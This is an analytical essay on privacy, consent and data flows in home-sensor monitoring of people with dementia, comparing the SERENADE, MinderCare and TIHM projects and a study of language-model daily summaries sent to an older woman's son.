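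The hospital gives the installers the patient's name, address and installation number. The system monitors configure the gateway and check that it works. The hospital gives them the installation number and the pseudonym, but no name. If the bathroom sensor stops working in installation 12, the monitors open a repair ticket for "installation 12", and the installers know which home to visit. The installers never learn the pseudonym, so they could not find the patient's record even if they saw the research database.

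This is separation of duties: each party gets only the data its own job requires.

| Party | What it knows about the person | What it sees of the sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital (data controller) | Name and medical records | Everything, including the results for each named patient |
| Installers | Name, address, phone number, map of the flat | Nothing |
| System monitors | The two codes | Some readings while checking the equipment, which they may not store or analyse |
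| University analysts | The pseudonym, the map of the flat, and notes on pets and regular visitors | All readings from the home, but only the results of the location analysis |
| Telemedicine platform | Holds the software that links pseudonyms to names | Stores the data |

The separation is weakest at the telemedicine platform, which has both the data and the means of linking them to names. Bettini and colleagues leave the platform out of their data-flow diagram because the hospital trusts it. They sensibly encrypt the table of names and log every access, but an administrator with enough privileges could still undo the pseudonymisation for every patient at once.

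The pseudonym is also reversible. The system generates it by encrypting the patient's identifying details with AES-256, a standard cipher, so anyone who obtained the key might be able to recover those details. A random number would avoid this risk because it contains no encrypted information about the patient.

### The map and the journeys

Data with the name removed can still identify someone through other details. A quasi-identifier is a detail that, when combined with facts from elsewhere, identifies someone or narrows the candidates to a few.

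For patients who agree, Google's location service records outdoor movements by tracking where their phone goes and when. The analysts never receive the coordinates, which could identify a patient because a phone usually spends the night at its owner's home and only one older person may live there. Each month the location file goes to a trusted server, where an algorithm checks for changes such as longer absences, a different grocery shop or apparently aimless wandering. It passes on a result such as "stopped going to her usual shop" without the shop's location.

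Bettini and colleagues would ideally run this algorithm on trusted hardware, which would keep even the server's operator from seeing the journeys. Many patients refused location tracking, so the team has location data for only a few.

The map of the flat is a less obvious quasi-identifier. Analysts need to know which room each motion sensor covers, so the installers draw a map and mark the sensors on it. Someone who had visited the flat, or seen its floor plan in a property advertisement, might recognise the map. The researchers acknowledge that it could in principle identify a patient but decided that its usefulness outweighed the risk. A list of the rooms, the doors between them and the sensors in each would probably have served the analysts nearly as well, and would be much harder to recognise.

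### What the device makers receive

The watch and the sleep mat, both made by Withings, send raw data through a phone app to the company's cloud. The toothbrush sends its data to its own maker in the same way. Patients have to register to use the apps, which gives each company their name and email address. Withings can therefore link a named patient to her heart rate, her sleep and the times she got out of bed, while the university's analysts, who work for the hospital, may not know who she is.

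Bettini and colleagues state this but do not treat it as a privacy threat. They define a threat as an unauthorised party acquiring sensitive data about an identified person, and the patients authorise the companies by consenting. They also list the companies as data processors. However, a company that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller, and the hospital then can't simply tell it what to do with the data.

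Similarly, Google collects patients' journeys before the project's server receives them, so withholding coordinates from the analysts protects patients' privacy from the university but not from Google. Some patients' phones may already have been recording their location, and joining SERENADE would have changed little for them. Anyone who switched the service on for the study gave Google a new record of their movements.

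Part of this disclosure looks avoidable. The toothbrush uses Bluetooth, and Civitarese and colleagues describe the gateway's software collecting the toothbrush data, so the maker's copy may have added little. The team could also have registered the apps under invented names and project email addresses, if the companies' terms allowed it. The makers would still have received the data, but without the most direct link to a person.

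### Could an insider work out who is who?

Bettini and colleagues consider it "very unlikely" that someone inside the project could identify a patient from the watch, tablet and home-sensor data. They argue that although a pattern may be unique, the analysts have no reasonable way of finding out from other sources whose it is.

This is convincing for an analyst who knows none of the patients and has only the coded files, because nobody publishes records of when people open their fridges that could be matched to the files. The mobile operator also has no patient's name to link to an internet address, because the university registered the gateways' SIM cards. But some homes may use Wi-Fi instead, and if the broadband contract is in the patient's name, the internet provider can link the address to the patient.

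The argument is weaker for an analyst who knows that a neighbour or a friend's mother is in the study, because she has to distinguish between only 18 people. Five yes-or-no facts could be enough if each divided the group about evenly, since 2⁵ is 32. The analysts already receive some useful facts, such as whether the patient has a pet and whether somebody visits regularly. The layout of the flat alone might be enough to identify the patient.

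Ordinary conversation could also connect a name to a record. The computer scientists and clinicians work closely together, and the installers and system monitors share a chat window. Civitarese and colleagues describe a patient who found the mat under the mattress, couldn't remember what it was and unplugged it. An analyst who heard from a colleague which patient this was could look for the record in which the sleep data suddenly stopped. A chat message that used a patient's name instead of her installation number would link her to her record even more directly, because the monitors also know the pseudonym. Bettini and colleagues recommend privacy training and legal obligations for insiders, which address this risk better than encryption does.

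The makers' clouds are the most serious problem for the claim, because they contain the link that Bettini and colleagues assume the analysts cannot get. The university has each patient's daily step count under a pseudonym, and Withings has the same count under the patient's name. Suppose daily totals are spread evenly between 1,000 and 6,000 steps. The chance that any of the other 17 patients matches a given patient's total on a given day is then about 17 in 5,000, or 0.3%. Two days of matching totals would practically prove that the records belong to the same person.

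An analyst would need the company's records to do this, which would require a leak, a dishonest employee or the company's cooperation. The risk on any one day is small, but it would last as long as both sets of records exist, and a match would attach the patient's name to data on her cooking, showers and memory tests as well as her steps. After the study, the team plans to anonymise the data by deleting the link between pseudonyms and names, then checking again for ways to identify people. Deleting that link will not be enough while a company keeps the same step counts with names.

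### What the gateway could have analysed

When the 2025 papers appeared, the team was using only basic statistics. For one patient, whom the researchers call Alice, the sensors recorded fewer hot lunches, more lunchtime outings, less deep sleep and more REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most. *X-BCD* (Civitarese and Bettini, 2026) contains a fuller analysis. It covers 17 of the 19 patients enrolled by then, eight with a neurodegenerative disease and nine without, with 12 to 30 months of data for each.

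Their software reduces each day to a few figures, such as minutes of deep sleep, number of steps and time spent cooking. It then looks for the dates of lasting changes in these figures. It divides the record into periods and adds up the squared distances between each day's figures and the average for its period. More periods always fit the data better, so the software adds a penalty of 60 for each dividing date and chooses the division with the lowest total. Each period must last at least about three months.

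The penalty determines how big a change must be for the software to detect it. The software measures each figure in standard deviations, a unit based on how much that figure varies over the patient's whole record. If one figure's average shifts by *d* standard deviations between a period of *a* days and the next period of *b* days, splitting the record between them lowers the total by *d*²*ab*/(*a* + *b*). For two periods of 180 days this is 90*d*², so a lasting shift in a single figure is enough to exceed the penalty of 60 if *d* is greater than about 0.82.

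Next, the software groups similar days into routines, for example weekday and weekend sleep, and compares the routines before and after each change. A routine may drift, disappear, split in two or merge with another. Finally, a medically trained language model describes the changes for the neurologist. In one example, it reports that Sunday steps fell from about 6,700 to 4,100 and that the most common weekday routine has disappeared. It suggests that the patient may be less able to keep up her habits.

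Nearly all of this could run on the gateway. The software analyses each patient separately, and 30 months of daily figures make a table of about 900 rows, which a mini-computer can easily handle. The language model, with 27 billion parameters, is the exception. Civitarese and Bettini ran it on a powerful server in their laboratory because privacy rules prohibited third-party models. A gateway could instead send the hospital the standard sentences that the software writes as input for the model, and the hospital could run the model. The method needs months of data to recognise a change, so it does not need a transfer every night.

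Local analysis would have improved privacy less than this suggests. According to the descriptions in *X-BCD*, the analysis uses 28 figures a day, apart from the calendar. Sixteen of them come from the watch and the mat, whose raw data have already gone to Withings. Local analysis would mainly have kept at home the cooking data and the many sensor readings that this analysis did not use.

The researchers would also have lost a good deal if the gateway had sent only summaries. They learned to recognise cooking by running tests and examining the raw temperature curves from patients' homes. They often had to distinguish a broken sensor from a changed habit, which required detailed data. They have not yet published an analysis of personal hygiene or outdoor movement, and could not go back to study either from summaries alone. The neurologists also checked the written descriptions against each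 patient's sensor data on the dashboard.

Comparing patients requires less detailed data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Home Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection*, Subagdja and colleagues (2026) trained a model to distinguish people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy people. Training such a model requires some form of data from both groups, but daily figures might be enough. Federated learning, which Civitarese and Bettini suggest for future work, might remove the need to collect even those.

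The results so far don't show that the monitoring can predict dementia. Patients with a neurodegenerative disease had more changes in their steps and cooking, while the others had more changes in their sleep. Civitarese and Bettini suggest that frequent changes in sleep are a sign of healthy flexibility but that frequent changes in walking reflect disruption. Both explanations are possible, but with 17 patients and no independent record of changes in their lives, almost any pattern could be plausibly explained afterwards. The signs are also uncertain. Clinicians thought Alice's sleep, which included additional REM, might indicate that her disease was progressing, whereas *X-BCD* cites reduced REM as a known marker of Alzheimer's disease.

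The neurologists confirmed that every description they reviewed matched the sensor data, though they found the detailed part too technical. However, the method has not yet had formal clinical validation.

Sending detailed data to the university is therefore defensible for a small study of volunteers. But Bettini and colleagues describe SERENADE as a pilot for a possible regional or national service. A service would use a finished method, so most of the reasons for collecting everything would no longer apply. The gateway could keep the readings and send the hospital a page of text before each visit. The neurologist would still learn from that page that the patient seems to be losing her routines, the most sensitive fact in the system.

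### Is SERENADE high-risk under the EU AI Act?

Bettini and colleagues write that the system counts as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act because it processes data that may reveal health conditions. That reason is wrong, because the Act classifies a system mainly by its intended use and the product rules that apply to it. Health data get special protection under a different law, the GDPR. A future product may still count as high-risk under the AI Act.

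The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two routes to high-risk status. The first covers AI that is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, but only if the product also needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The second covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and access to essential services.

Medical devices fall under the product route. According to a table published by the Medical Device Coordination Group, which advises on the EU's device rules, AI devices in class IIa and above meet both conditions, while ordinary class I devices do not (MDCG, 2025). Software that supplies information for diagnosis generally belongs in class IIa or higher. SERENADE would therefore probably be high-risk if a company sold it to hospitals to help them detect the onset of dementia.

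The pilot's status under the Act is less clear. The Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, but SERENADE's clinicians also use the results to support their diagnoses. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the medical device rules do not meet the Act's high-risk conditions, but a university wrote SERENADE's software.

SERENADE is less likely to be classed as high-risk under Annex III, since monitoring someone's health at home is not in itself one of the listed uses. That could change if a public body used the results to decide who receives care services. Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence a decision, but it never exempts systems that profile people. SERENADE builds a detailed profile of each patient's habits, so it could not use this exemption.

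Bettini and colleagues also argue that SERENADE complies with the rules because it makes no diagnosis and clinicians remain in control. The Act does require human oversight of high-risk systems, but it also requires the provider to manage risks, document the system and show that it is accurate, regardless of how well clinicians oversee it.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A commercial version of SERENADE would most likely have until August 2028.

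Processing data locally does not change whether a system is classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that software can be high-risk whether it is supplied as a remote service or built into a product. The intended purpose, which the provider defines in the instructions and sales material, matters much more. The Commission also expects many consumer systems, such as smart home appliances, to fall outside the high-risk rules. A company that sold similar sensors to families for "peace of mind", with no medical claims, might therefore have none of these duties, even if it recorded the same fridge use and disturbed sleep.

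## MinderCare: home sensors read by an NHS team

MinderCare, a British service for people with dementia, uses sensors similar to those in SERENADE, whose researchers only observed their patients. In MinderCare, a National Health Service (NHS) team looks at the data every day and gets in touch if a resident seems to be falling ill.

Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, which runs several London hospitals, set up MinderCare with the UK Dementia Research Institute (UK DRI). Recruitment began in March 2025, and Digital Health's *Imperial trials at-home monitoring service for dementia patients* (2025) reported the public launch that August. MinderCare is also a research study, which affects who may agree on a resident's behalf.

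### From the mattress to a phone call

The equipment consists of door, appliance and movement sensors and a mat under the mattress that measures movement, breathing and heart rate. None of it records sound or video, according to Andrews in *Innovative home monitoring service aims to improve care for people with dementia*. ISRCTN's *MinderCare* (2025), the study's entry in a public register of trials, states that residents can choose a smaller set of sensors or only the mat. With the mat alone, the team gets no data on the fridge, the front door or most visitors, but it still gets the resident's heart rate all night.

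A gateway sends the data to a platform called Minder, where software looks for signs of infection, disturbed sleep, changed routines and danger at night. A monitoring team first checks whether a technical fault caused an alert. If the alert seems real, a nurse-led clinical team decides whether to contact the resident or a carer, give advice, change the care plan or involve other professionals. MinderCare is not an emergency service, so residents still need another way to call for help if they fall at night.

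Andrews describes Edith, an 83-year-old user who lives with her son Lee in West London. She had had falls and trouble breathing, and found it reassuring that the hospital team was looking out for her, "especially when Lee isn't here". Her story shows that some residents want somebody outside the home to see the data, but the organisations that run the service chose it, so it doesn't show what a typical resident thinks.

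### "Limited data shared centrally"

UK DRI's *Minder*, a page about the platform's pilot in around 100 homes, says the system protects privacy "with limited data shared centrally" but does not define "limited".

Payam Barnaghi, a computer scientist at Imperial College London who helped develop the technology, writes in *How AI can support those living with dementia* (2024) that motion sensors send a signal to a cloud system when someone walks past, and that the system receives heart and breathing rates continuously. The algorithms run in the cloud too. The ISRCTN entry for MinderCare also says that the sensors transmit data before the platform analyses it.

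Little analysis therefore seems to happen in the home. The platform receives a timed list of events and vital signs and works out everything else from that list. In CNIL's terms, the data go from IN to OUT.

Most families would probably take "limited data shared centrally" to mean that the detailed record stayed in the house, though "limited" could fairly mean that the platform receives no pictures, sound or names. The data are pseudonymised, which is worth having. According to ISRCTN, identifying details are stored separately on a secure NHS drive that only authorised trust staff can open, while the study data are on servers hosted by Imperial College London.

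The institute once had a plan that matched the phrase better. UK DRI's *Barnaghi Lab* lists building on Databox as one of the laboratory's three main objectives. A device in the home would analyse personal data there, or remove sensitive information before sharing it, and models would learn from many homes through federated learning.

The plan does not appear to have reached the service. Hamed Haddadi, who led the Databox project, was also a co-investigator at the dementia centre. By January 2022, his *Research Statement* (Haddadi, 2022) described his work there as private analysis on wearables and mobile devices, and listed Databox separately. Barnaghi's account of 2024 and the MinderCare registration do not mention Databox. None of these sources explains the change. Databox's original grant ran for three years from October 2016, according to Imperial College London's *EPSRC Databox Project*,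 so it had only a few months left when the centre opened in June 2019, which can't have helped. The researchers were also still developing their algorithms, which required data from many homes in one place.

### How good is the infection alert?

People with dementia often struggle to describe symptoms, so an infection may go unnoticed until they need hospital care. Barnaghi attributes about 23% of hospital admissions among people with dementia to preventable causes. Urinary infections are one of the main reasons for admission, along with falls, hip fractures and breathing problems.

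The most detailed evidence comes from the 117-person study in *Digital remote monitoring for screening and early detection of urinary tract infections*. Its model gives each day a risk score, which the researchers labelled green (up to 30%), red (above 80%) or amber (in between). The model caught about 75% of infections and wrongly flagged 12% of other cases, but these headline figures leave out the amber scores, where predictions were less certain. Without this sorting, it caught 65% of infections and wrongly flagged 29% of the cases without one. When the researchers ran the model on eight weeks of ordinary data in late 2022, 69% of days were amber, 25% green and 6% red.

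Even red alerts are likely to be wrong often in daily use. In the test data, 77% of red alerts were correct, but there was roughly one infection for every three negative results. Infections are much rarer on ordinary days. Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 green or red days were infection days. The model would correctly flag about 15 of them, but it would also flag 12.1% of the other 980, or about 119, so only one red alert in nine would be right. Any realistic figure in place of the assumed 20 would still give a much lower share of correct alerts than the test did. Barnaghi accordingly presents the alert as a screening tool that prompts the team to take a urine sample.

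The workload looks manageable, since 100 residents would produce about six red infection alerts a day at the rate in the study, and four clinical staff supported the Minder pilot.

The model performed almost as well on data from two days before the urine test as on data from the day itself, which suggests that it could give useful early warning. However, a resident's number of previous infections was among the strongest contributors to the score, and that number doesn't change over two days, so part of the apparent warning may just reflect which residents are prone to infections. Barnaghi also reports that most of the people whose infections the system missed were women over 65, who are at higher risk than men. *Urinary Tract Infection Detection in Digital Remote Monitoring* (2025) proposes improvements to the Minder team's algorithm.

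No evidence yet shows whether MinderCare keeps people well. By September 2026 the team had enrolled 132 people, of whom 103 were still using the service (Jeyasingh-Jacob, Tecilla and colleagues, 2026, *MinderCare*). The researchers plan to close the database for analysis in early 2027. Their main analysis will compare the number of days residents spend alive and out of hospital over a year with the number for similar patients identified from health records.

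This design, called target trial emulation, uses existing records to imitate a randomised trial. It costs less than a real trial and doesn't deny anyone the service. But people who accept sensors may have more attentive families or closer contact with their doctors, and medical records may not show this. If people with sensors then spend less time in hospital, the sensors may not be the reason.

In UK DRI's *Launching*, Trevor Truman, who cared for his wife at home, recalls a call about her blood pressure from the monitoring team of an earlier project, Technology Integrated Health Management (TIHM). The couple saw her GP, who prescribed new medication that day. This is a good example of what such a service can do. But the couple took the blood pressure readings themselves, whereas MinderCare relies on sensors that the resident does not have to operate, so the value of those sensors will need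 to be shown separately.

### Why clinicians want the detail

Barnaghi compares two real patients who were both active at night. One moved around the house, while the other, who had a urinary infection, mainly went to the bathroom. A nurse might worry more about falls for the first and arrange a urine test for the second. To tell them apart, the nurse needs to see which rooms they went to, because the summary "active at night" would be true of both.

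Detailed data also helps the nurse when she rings. Jo James, the nurse consultant who runs the service, told the trade publication THIIS that the notifications and data give her team "the prompts and context" for timely contact. The monitoring team also needs the underlying signals to recognise faults, since a faulty bathroom sensor that fires repeatedly could produce data that looks very much like an infection.

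Researchers need more data than nurses do, because training a model takes sensor data from many people together with confirmed episodes of illness. They also need data from many people to find groups for whom the model works badly, such as the women whose infections it missed. They need such data even to interpret ordinary measurements. David, Kolanko and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Monitoring of Physiology in People Living With Dementia*, followed 82 people for about two years to find out what their readings normally looked like at home.

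The finished infection model could run on a home gateway, though, because the best-performing version was logistic regression, which needs little more than a weighted sum of the measurements. The model used three days of data at a time, so the gateway could keep the detailed record at home and send the nurse those three days only after a red alert. Red alerts on 6% of days would mean about 22 a year, so she would see at most 66 days of infection data a year.

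One drawback of this is that other alerts, such as those for sleep, would release further data. The team would also find it harder to investigate an infection that the model had missed, because no alert would have released the record. Still, some residents might want the nurse's help without contributing to research, and local analysis could allow that. MinderCare lets residents limit what it records by choosing a smaller set of sensors, but they can't choose where the data is analysed.

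### Fifty-six people in a public dataset

The TIHM researchers shared data far beyond a hospital team by putting the records of 56 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment online. The records cover 2,803 days in total, or about 50 days per person. The dataset, described in *TIHM* (Palermo, Chen and colleagues, 2023), includes motion and door signals with the time to the second and the place, such as the bathroom or the fridge door. For 17 people, it also includes minute-by-minute records of sleep stage, heart rate and breathing. Other tables give blood pressure, weight and confirmed episodes of agitation.

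All 56 participants had the capacity to consent when they joined, and all agreed to publication. The team left out anything they asked it not to share. It removed names, gave each person a random code and published ages only in three broad bands. Palermo and colleagues describe the result as fully anonymised.

That is a strong claim for such detailed records. The dates appear to be real, because activity drops sharply on 14 June 2019, when the project's server failed. Thirteen participants were in their nineties. Suppose a neighbour knew that a woman of 93 had taken part and remembered which night in May an ambulance came for her. He could search the records of women in the oldest age band for one where the front door opened that night and the bed then stayed empty. If only one matched, he would also learn her weight, her bathroom visits and her episodes of agitation.

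This attack is hypothetical, and a stranger without such knowledge would not succeed. But anyone can download these files, whereas SERENADE's coded files were open only to people inside the project. A participant who changed her mind could not recall copies that others had already downloaded.

The records also cover people other than the participants. Forty-one of the 56 participants lived with a partner, and Palermo and colleagues point out that the motion data include carers and visitors. The public data therefore include partners' trips to the bathroom, mixed in with the participants' own.

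In return, researchers anywhere can test ideas without putting sensors into more homes. In *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection*, Mou, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the dataset for signs of delirium, a sudden state of confusion that doctors often miss in people with dementia. Only 13 participants had enough usable data. Two methods each flagged nearly one day in six as unusual, but for any one participant they agreed at most 40% of the time, and for some not at all. The researchers had no diagnoses to check the results against. They also counted a day as showing infection if the participant's temperature was abnormal and there were more than ten bathroom visits, which in a shared home would include the partner's.

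Mou and colleagues present this as a source of hypotheses, and it is reasonable early research. It also shows how data can be used once participants agree to its publication. They lived with the sensors in 2019, and seven years later people they had never met were searching records of their bathroom visits for signs of a different illness. Some participants may no longer be able to understand if asked whether they mind.

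MinderCare's plans for sharing data have become more cautious. The original plan in its registration was a publicly available repository. Since July 2026 the plan has been to give access through Dementias Platform UK, subject to approval and to participants' consent, although a summary line in the registration still refers to a public repository. Controlled access would suit MinderCare better because, unlike TIHM, it also enrols people who cannot consent.

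### Consultees advise, but do not consent

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs decisions for adults who cannot make their own. Capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time. A resident lacks it if a condition such as dementia leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up or communicate her choice. A diagnosis alone does not prove that she lacks capacity, and she may have been able to decide about the sensors even if she forgets them a week later.

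If she has capacity, only she can agree to join MinderCare. If she lacks it, the researchers must ask a consultee. A personal consultee is someone who cares for her without pay or takes an interest in her welfare, usually a relative or friend. If nobody suitable is available, the researchers find a nominated consultee, who must have no connection with the project.

The consultee advises on whether the resident should take part and, above all, on what she would probably have wanted. A daughter may think the sensors are a good idea but still have to report that her mother would have hated them. If the consultee thinks the resident would have refused, the researchers may not enrol her. Favourable advice allows them to enrol her, but they remain responsible for protecting her.

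Even researchers blur this distinction. In the infection study, consultees signed what *Digital remote monitoring for screening and early detection of urinary tract infections* calls a "declaration of consent". A son who sees the word "consent" may well think the choice is his and answer according to his own wishes. He has his own reasons to say yes, since the service may save him worry and journeys. The case of the Sensi microphone illustrates a related problem, family pressure on residents who can decide for themselves.

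A nominated consultee has the opposite weakness. If the infection study could find no relative or friend, it turned to a professional such as a key worker, who may know little about how a resident felt about privacy before her illness. But without this option, the study would exclude people who have no relative or friend to consult. TIHM accepted only people who had capacity and a study partner, usually a carer, to attend assessments with them. MinderCare requires neither, which seems right, because a woman with advanced dementia who lives alone has perhaps the most to gain from someone noticing that she is ill.

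The Act also bars research from interfering significantly with the privacy of participants who lack capacity if it offers them no potential benefit. MinderCare's researchers can cite the nurse who acts on the alerts as a potential benefit. Enrolling such people in England would be much harder for a study that only observed them, as SERENADE does, and publishing their data would be hard to justify as a benefit to them.

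### Refusing without words

A resident who lacks capacity can still refuse. Under the Act, researchers may not do anything she appears to object to, in words or by resisting, unless it is meant to protect her from harm or to relieve pain or discomfort. If she indicates in any way that she wants to leave the study, they must withdraw her without delay. The main exception is treatment that would be dangerous to stop.

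Under these rules, a resident who unplugs a sensor may be objecting to it. Lee and colleagues treated the 84-year-old woman who unplugged her geophones as a case of tampering. The original MinderCare registration likewise listed "devices being moved or unplugged" as an example of a problem that would count towards system reliability. Engineers have good reason to count these events, but somebody also needs to ask whether the resident was objecting. The team could, for instance, have a nurse visit before anyone reconnects a sensor that a resident has unplugged twice.

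To object, Edith also has to know that the sensors are there. MinderCare's devices are deliberately discreet, which makes them more pleasant to live with, and she no longer notices hers much. But Lahr, Schulze and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice*, warn that people are more likely to forget sensors that they can hardly see. They also note that a patient can take off a watch but can avoid room sensors only by refusing consent or staying out of range. In a small flat with a sensor in every room, she would have to leave home to stay out of range.

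Twenty-nine people have left MinderCare so far, mainly because they died or moved into a care home, so the number of departures does not show how many residents disliked being monitored. The registration does not specify what happens to data already collected from people who leave.

### As capacity declines

Dementia gets worse, so a resident who agreed in March may be unable to make the same decision by autumn. MinderCare therefore assesses capacity throughout the study. If she loses capacity, the team cannot rely on her earlier consent alone and needs a consultee's advice about whether she should continue. The Act also forbids researchers to act against any earlier statement of hers that she has not withdrawn.

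The most useful time to ask about the future is therefore at the start. A nurse could ask the resident whether the monitoring should continue once she no longer understands it, which relatives may hear about the results, whether researchers may share her data and what behaviour the team should take as a "no". Her answers would guide a consultee much better than a general impression of her character. Vilor-Tejedor, van Vorstenbosch and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in dementia care*, likewise call for safeguards that adapt as capacity changes. They suggest that people with dementia and their carers help decide on trade-offs, such as analysing data on the device instead of in the cloud, or checking in occasionally instead of monitoring continuously.

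The legal position would change again if MinderCare became ordinary care, and residents who lack capacity could have less protection even with the same sensor mat under the mattress. Jeyasingh-Jacob and colleagues report that they have secured funding to continue and expand the service beyond 2026. Outside research, there is no consultee. Clinicians decide what is in the best interests of a resident who lacks capacity, unless she has given someone a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare or a court has appointed a deputy with that power. Clinicians must consider her wishes and consult her family, but they would no longer have to follow a daughter's view that her mother would have refused.

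### What relatives may see

Swiss law gives relatives a stronger position. Lahr and colleagues explain that relatives in Switzerland may decide for a patient who lacks capacity, and that this role entitles them to see certain sensor data. They trust most relatives to put the patient first but add that curiosity may lead some to seek information that should stay private. For example, a son deciding about a bed sensor might need to know that his mother falls at night, but he does not need to know who visited her on Sunday.

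Being a consultee in England does not give someone a right to the resident's data. MinderCare sends its alerts and reports to the professional teams, who contact a carer when they think it appropriate, so a son has to go through a nurse to learn what the record shows. This protects the resident's privacy from her family but lets hospital staff and researchers see more. Some residents would prefer the reverse. TIHM gave relatives more access. Truman, for example, could show the GP his wife's data on his own tablet.

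Lahr and colleagues nevertheless make a strong case for monitoring some people who cannot consent. They consider a confused patient in a psychiatric hospital who is likely to fall but does not recognise the danger. They recommend an unobtrusive sensor that alerts a nurse when the patient starts to get out of bed. The alternative may be physical restraint or a member of staff constantly in the room, both of which intrude much more. Leaving such patients out of research would also leave doctors with little evidence about how to care for them.

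They are less convincing about harm. They argue that hospitals and nursing homes presumably don't use sensor information to hurt patients, and that storing it for a patient's health is justifiable even though older generations may know little about data privacy. But people who know little about a risk have not accepted it. The hospital example also depends on a nurse being a few steps away. Lahr and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is harder at home, where there are more rooms to cover and the person who receives the alert may be far away.

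Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues worry more that summaries and risk scores could start to "speak for" the resident, and that people around her may rely on them instead of asking her. MinderCare's nurses reduce this danger when they phone her, provided the service keeps enough nurses.

The data can also affect where she lives. If the record shows her walking around at three in the morning, a nurse might suggest a night light and a review of her tablets. Her family might conclude from the same record that she can no longer live alone. She might have welcomed the sensors as a way to improve her care but refused them if they could be used to argue that she should move. The consultee has to advise before anyone knows how the data will be used.

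## Daily AI summaries of a mother's day sent to her son

In MinderCare, nurses decide what a resident's family hears about the sensor data. In 2026, a team led by Northeastern University in Boston tried a more direct approach with an 81-year-old woman and her son. A language model turned her sensor data into a short summary of her day, which her son could read on a website each morning. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* describes three months of using these summaries.

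The team first interviewed 12 relatives of older people and two older women, showing them sample summaries based on somebody else's data. The relatives liked the summaries, and most wanted even more detail. Neither woman saw anything she would want to withhold, and one called herself "an open book". The researchers doubted that anyone could judge the loss of privacy from samples about a stranger, so they recruited a mother and son to try summaries of the mother's own days.

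The mother lives alone with her dog in a community for independent older people in the south-eastern United States. She is healthy, walks the dog three times a day and goes to exercise classes. Her only child, a 51-year-old son, lives 20 minutes away and phones on Sundays. He wanted to know only that she was "up and alive" and had not fallen, and she only wanted him to know each morning that she had woken up safely.

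### From sensor readings to one daily text

The researchers put 33 sensors in her flat: 17 motion sensors, 12 contact sensors on doors, drawers and cupboards, and four power sensors on the cooker, microwave, television and bedside lamp. She also wore a smartwatch that measured her steps, heart rate and breathing.

Two earlier tools helped turn the readings into prose. *Vital Insight* (2024) describes the first, which was for researchers who study such data. Software writes each reading as a sentence with a time, for instance that the phone's battery was at 60% at 07:10. Heart rate changes too often for that, so a single sentence lists a series of values. The software sorts the sentences by time and sends them to a language model one hour at a time, along with the previous hour's summary. The model summarises each hour and then condenses the 24 hourly summaries into one for the day.

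The second tool, GLOSS (Choube, Le and colleagues, 2025), answers questions about sensor data in ordinary language. It divides the work among several AI agents. One plans the answer, and another writes and runs code that fetches the data and does the calculations. Others put the results into words and decide whether they need more data. The Northeastern team asked GLOSS for a paragraph on each topic, let it use the hourly summaries, and joined the paragraphs into one daily text. The son's version had a one-sentence overview, then sections on device use, activity and health.

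A hosted model, which runs on its supplier's servers, wrote the summaries. The initial design used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the cheaper GPT-4o mini replaced it during the three months. The researchers state that no raw sensor data went to OpenAI because GLOSS ran its code locally, meaning on their own system rather than in the mother's flat. Their statement covers only raw data, one of the five levels of data. A sentence about movement in the kitchen at 07:12 is an event, and the *Vital Insight* method sends the model thousands of such details. It also sends lists of heart-rate values, which are arguably raw data with a few words around them.

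The study therefore cannot show how well local processing works, but it shows how a family reacts to the summaries. A model on a home gateway could have written the same summaries, which would have kept the readings from the university and OpenAI without changing what the son read.

The website delivered summaries on 90 of 93 days. The mother opened it on 95.6% of those days and the son on 90.0%. He did not want to miss a day, partly for her safety and partly to give the researchers useful feedback. She enjoyed looking for mistakes.

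### Accurate sentences that gave a false picture

On 3 June the model wrote that the mother had "remained mostly sedentary", had moved around a little at home, probably to prepare food, and had slept well. She told the researchers that the summaries were inaccurate, but was surprised when they went through several days with her and found only one factual error, about whether she had gone back to sleep at half past five one morning. The overall impression bothered her. She said, "the summary makes it look like I do absolutely nothing."

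The sensors were all indoors. Making a cup of tea might set off a motion sensor, a cupboard, the fridge and the microwave within five minutes. An hour's walk with the dog would register in the hall on the way out and again on the way back. The only other record would be steps on the watch, which also counted steps indoors. The model therefore had a lot of data about the kitchen and hardly any about the walk, and its summaries were just as uneven. A more capable model might have allowed for the gap, but it would have had no more data about the walk.

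Time outdoors is also what many older people would most like such a record to show. Caldeira, Nurain and colleagues (2023), in *How do I compare to the other people?*, interviewed 12 people who had motion sensors at home during a two-and-a-half-year study. Looking at their own data, the participants saw time away from home as a sign of an active life. They did not find the system intrusive, but they were reading about themselves and did not have to consider how a son would interpret the data.

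The Northeastern team told the model always to mention when the mother left the flat and came back. The team also gave it the community's calendar of events and her average step count over 30 days, so that it would compare her activity with her own average. After the next check-in, the team added her usual routine. The son found the new summaries more useful. "Leaving the home's more interesting to me," he said.

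These fixes made the summaries fairer to the mother by disclosing more about her. The system could show that she was active only by reporting when she was out. A resident who wants to keep her outings private may have to accept summaries that make her look housebound.

The summaries missed some things because no sensor in the flat could detect them. When the mother had a fever and a bad cough, the model described her day as restful. She left the summary unchanged and messaged her son through the website to say she had felt awful. He was glad of the message, and thought that sensors able to detect such an illness would be too invasive.

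### The nap that never happened

The added routine soon caused a new kind of error. It included the mother's usual early-afternoon nap, and one day in July the model reported a nap while she was at the doctor's. It also mentioned a yoga class from the community's calendar that she had not attended. The researchers think the model invented the nap by combining some movement in the flat with her usual schedule, but they don't explain what had moved. It may have been the dog, which she blamed another time, when the model reported that she had woken at four in the morning.

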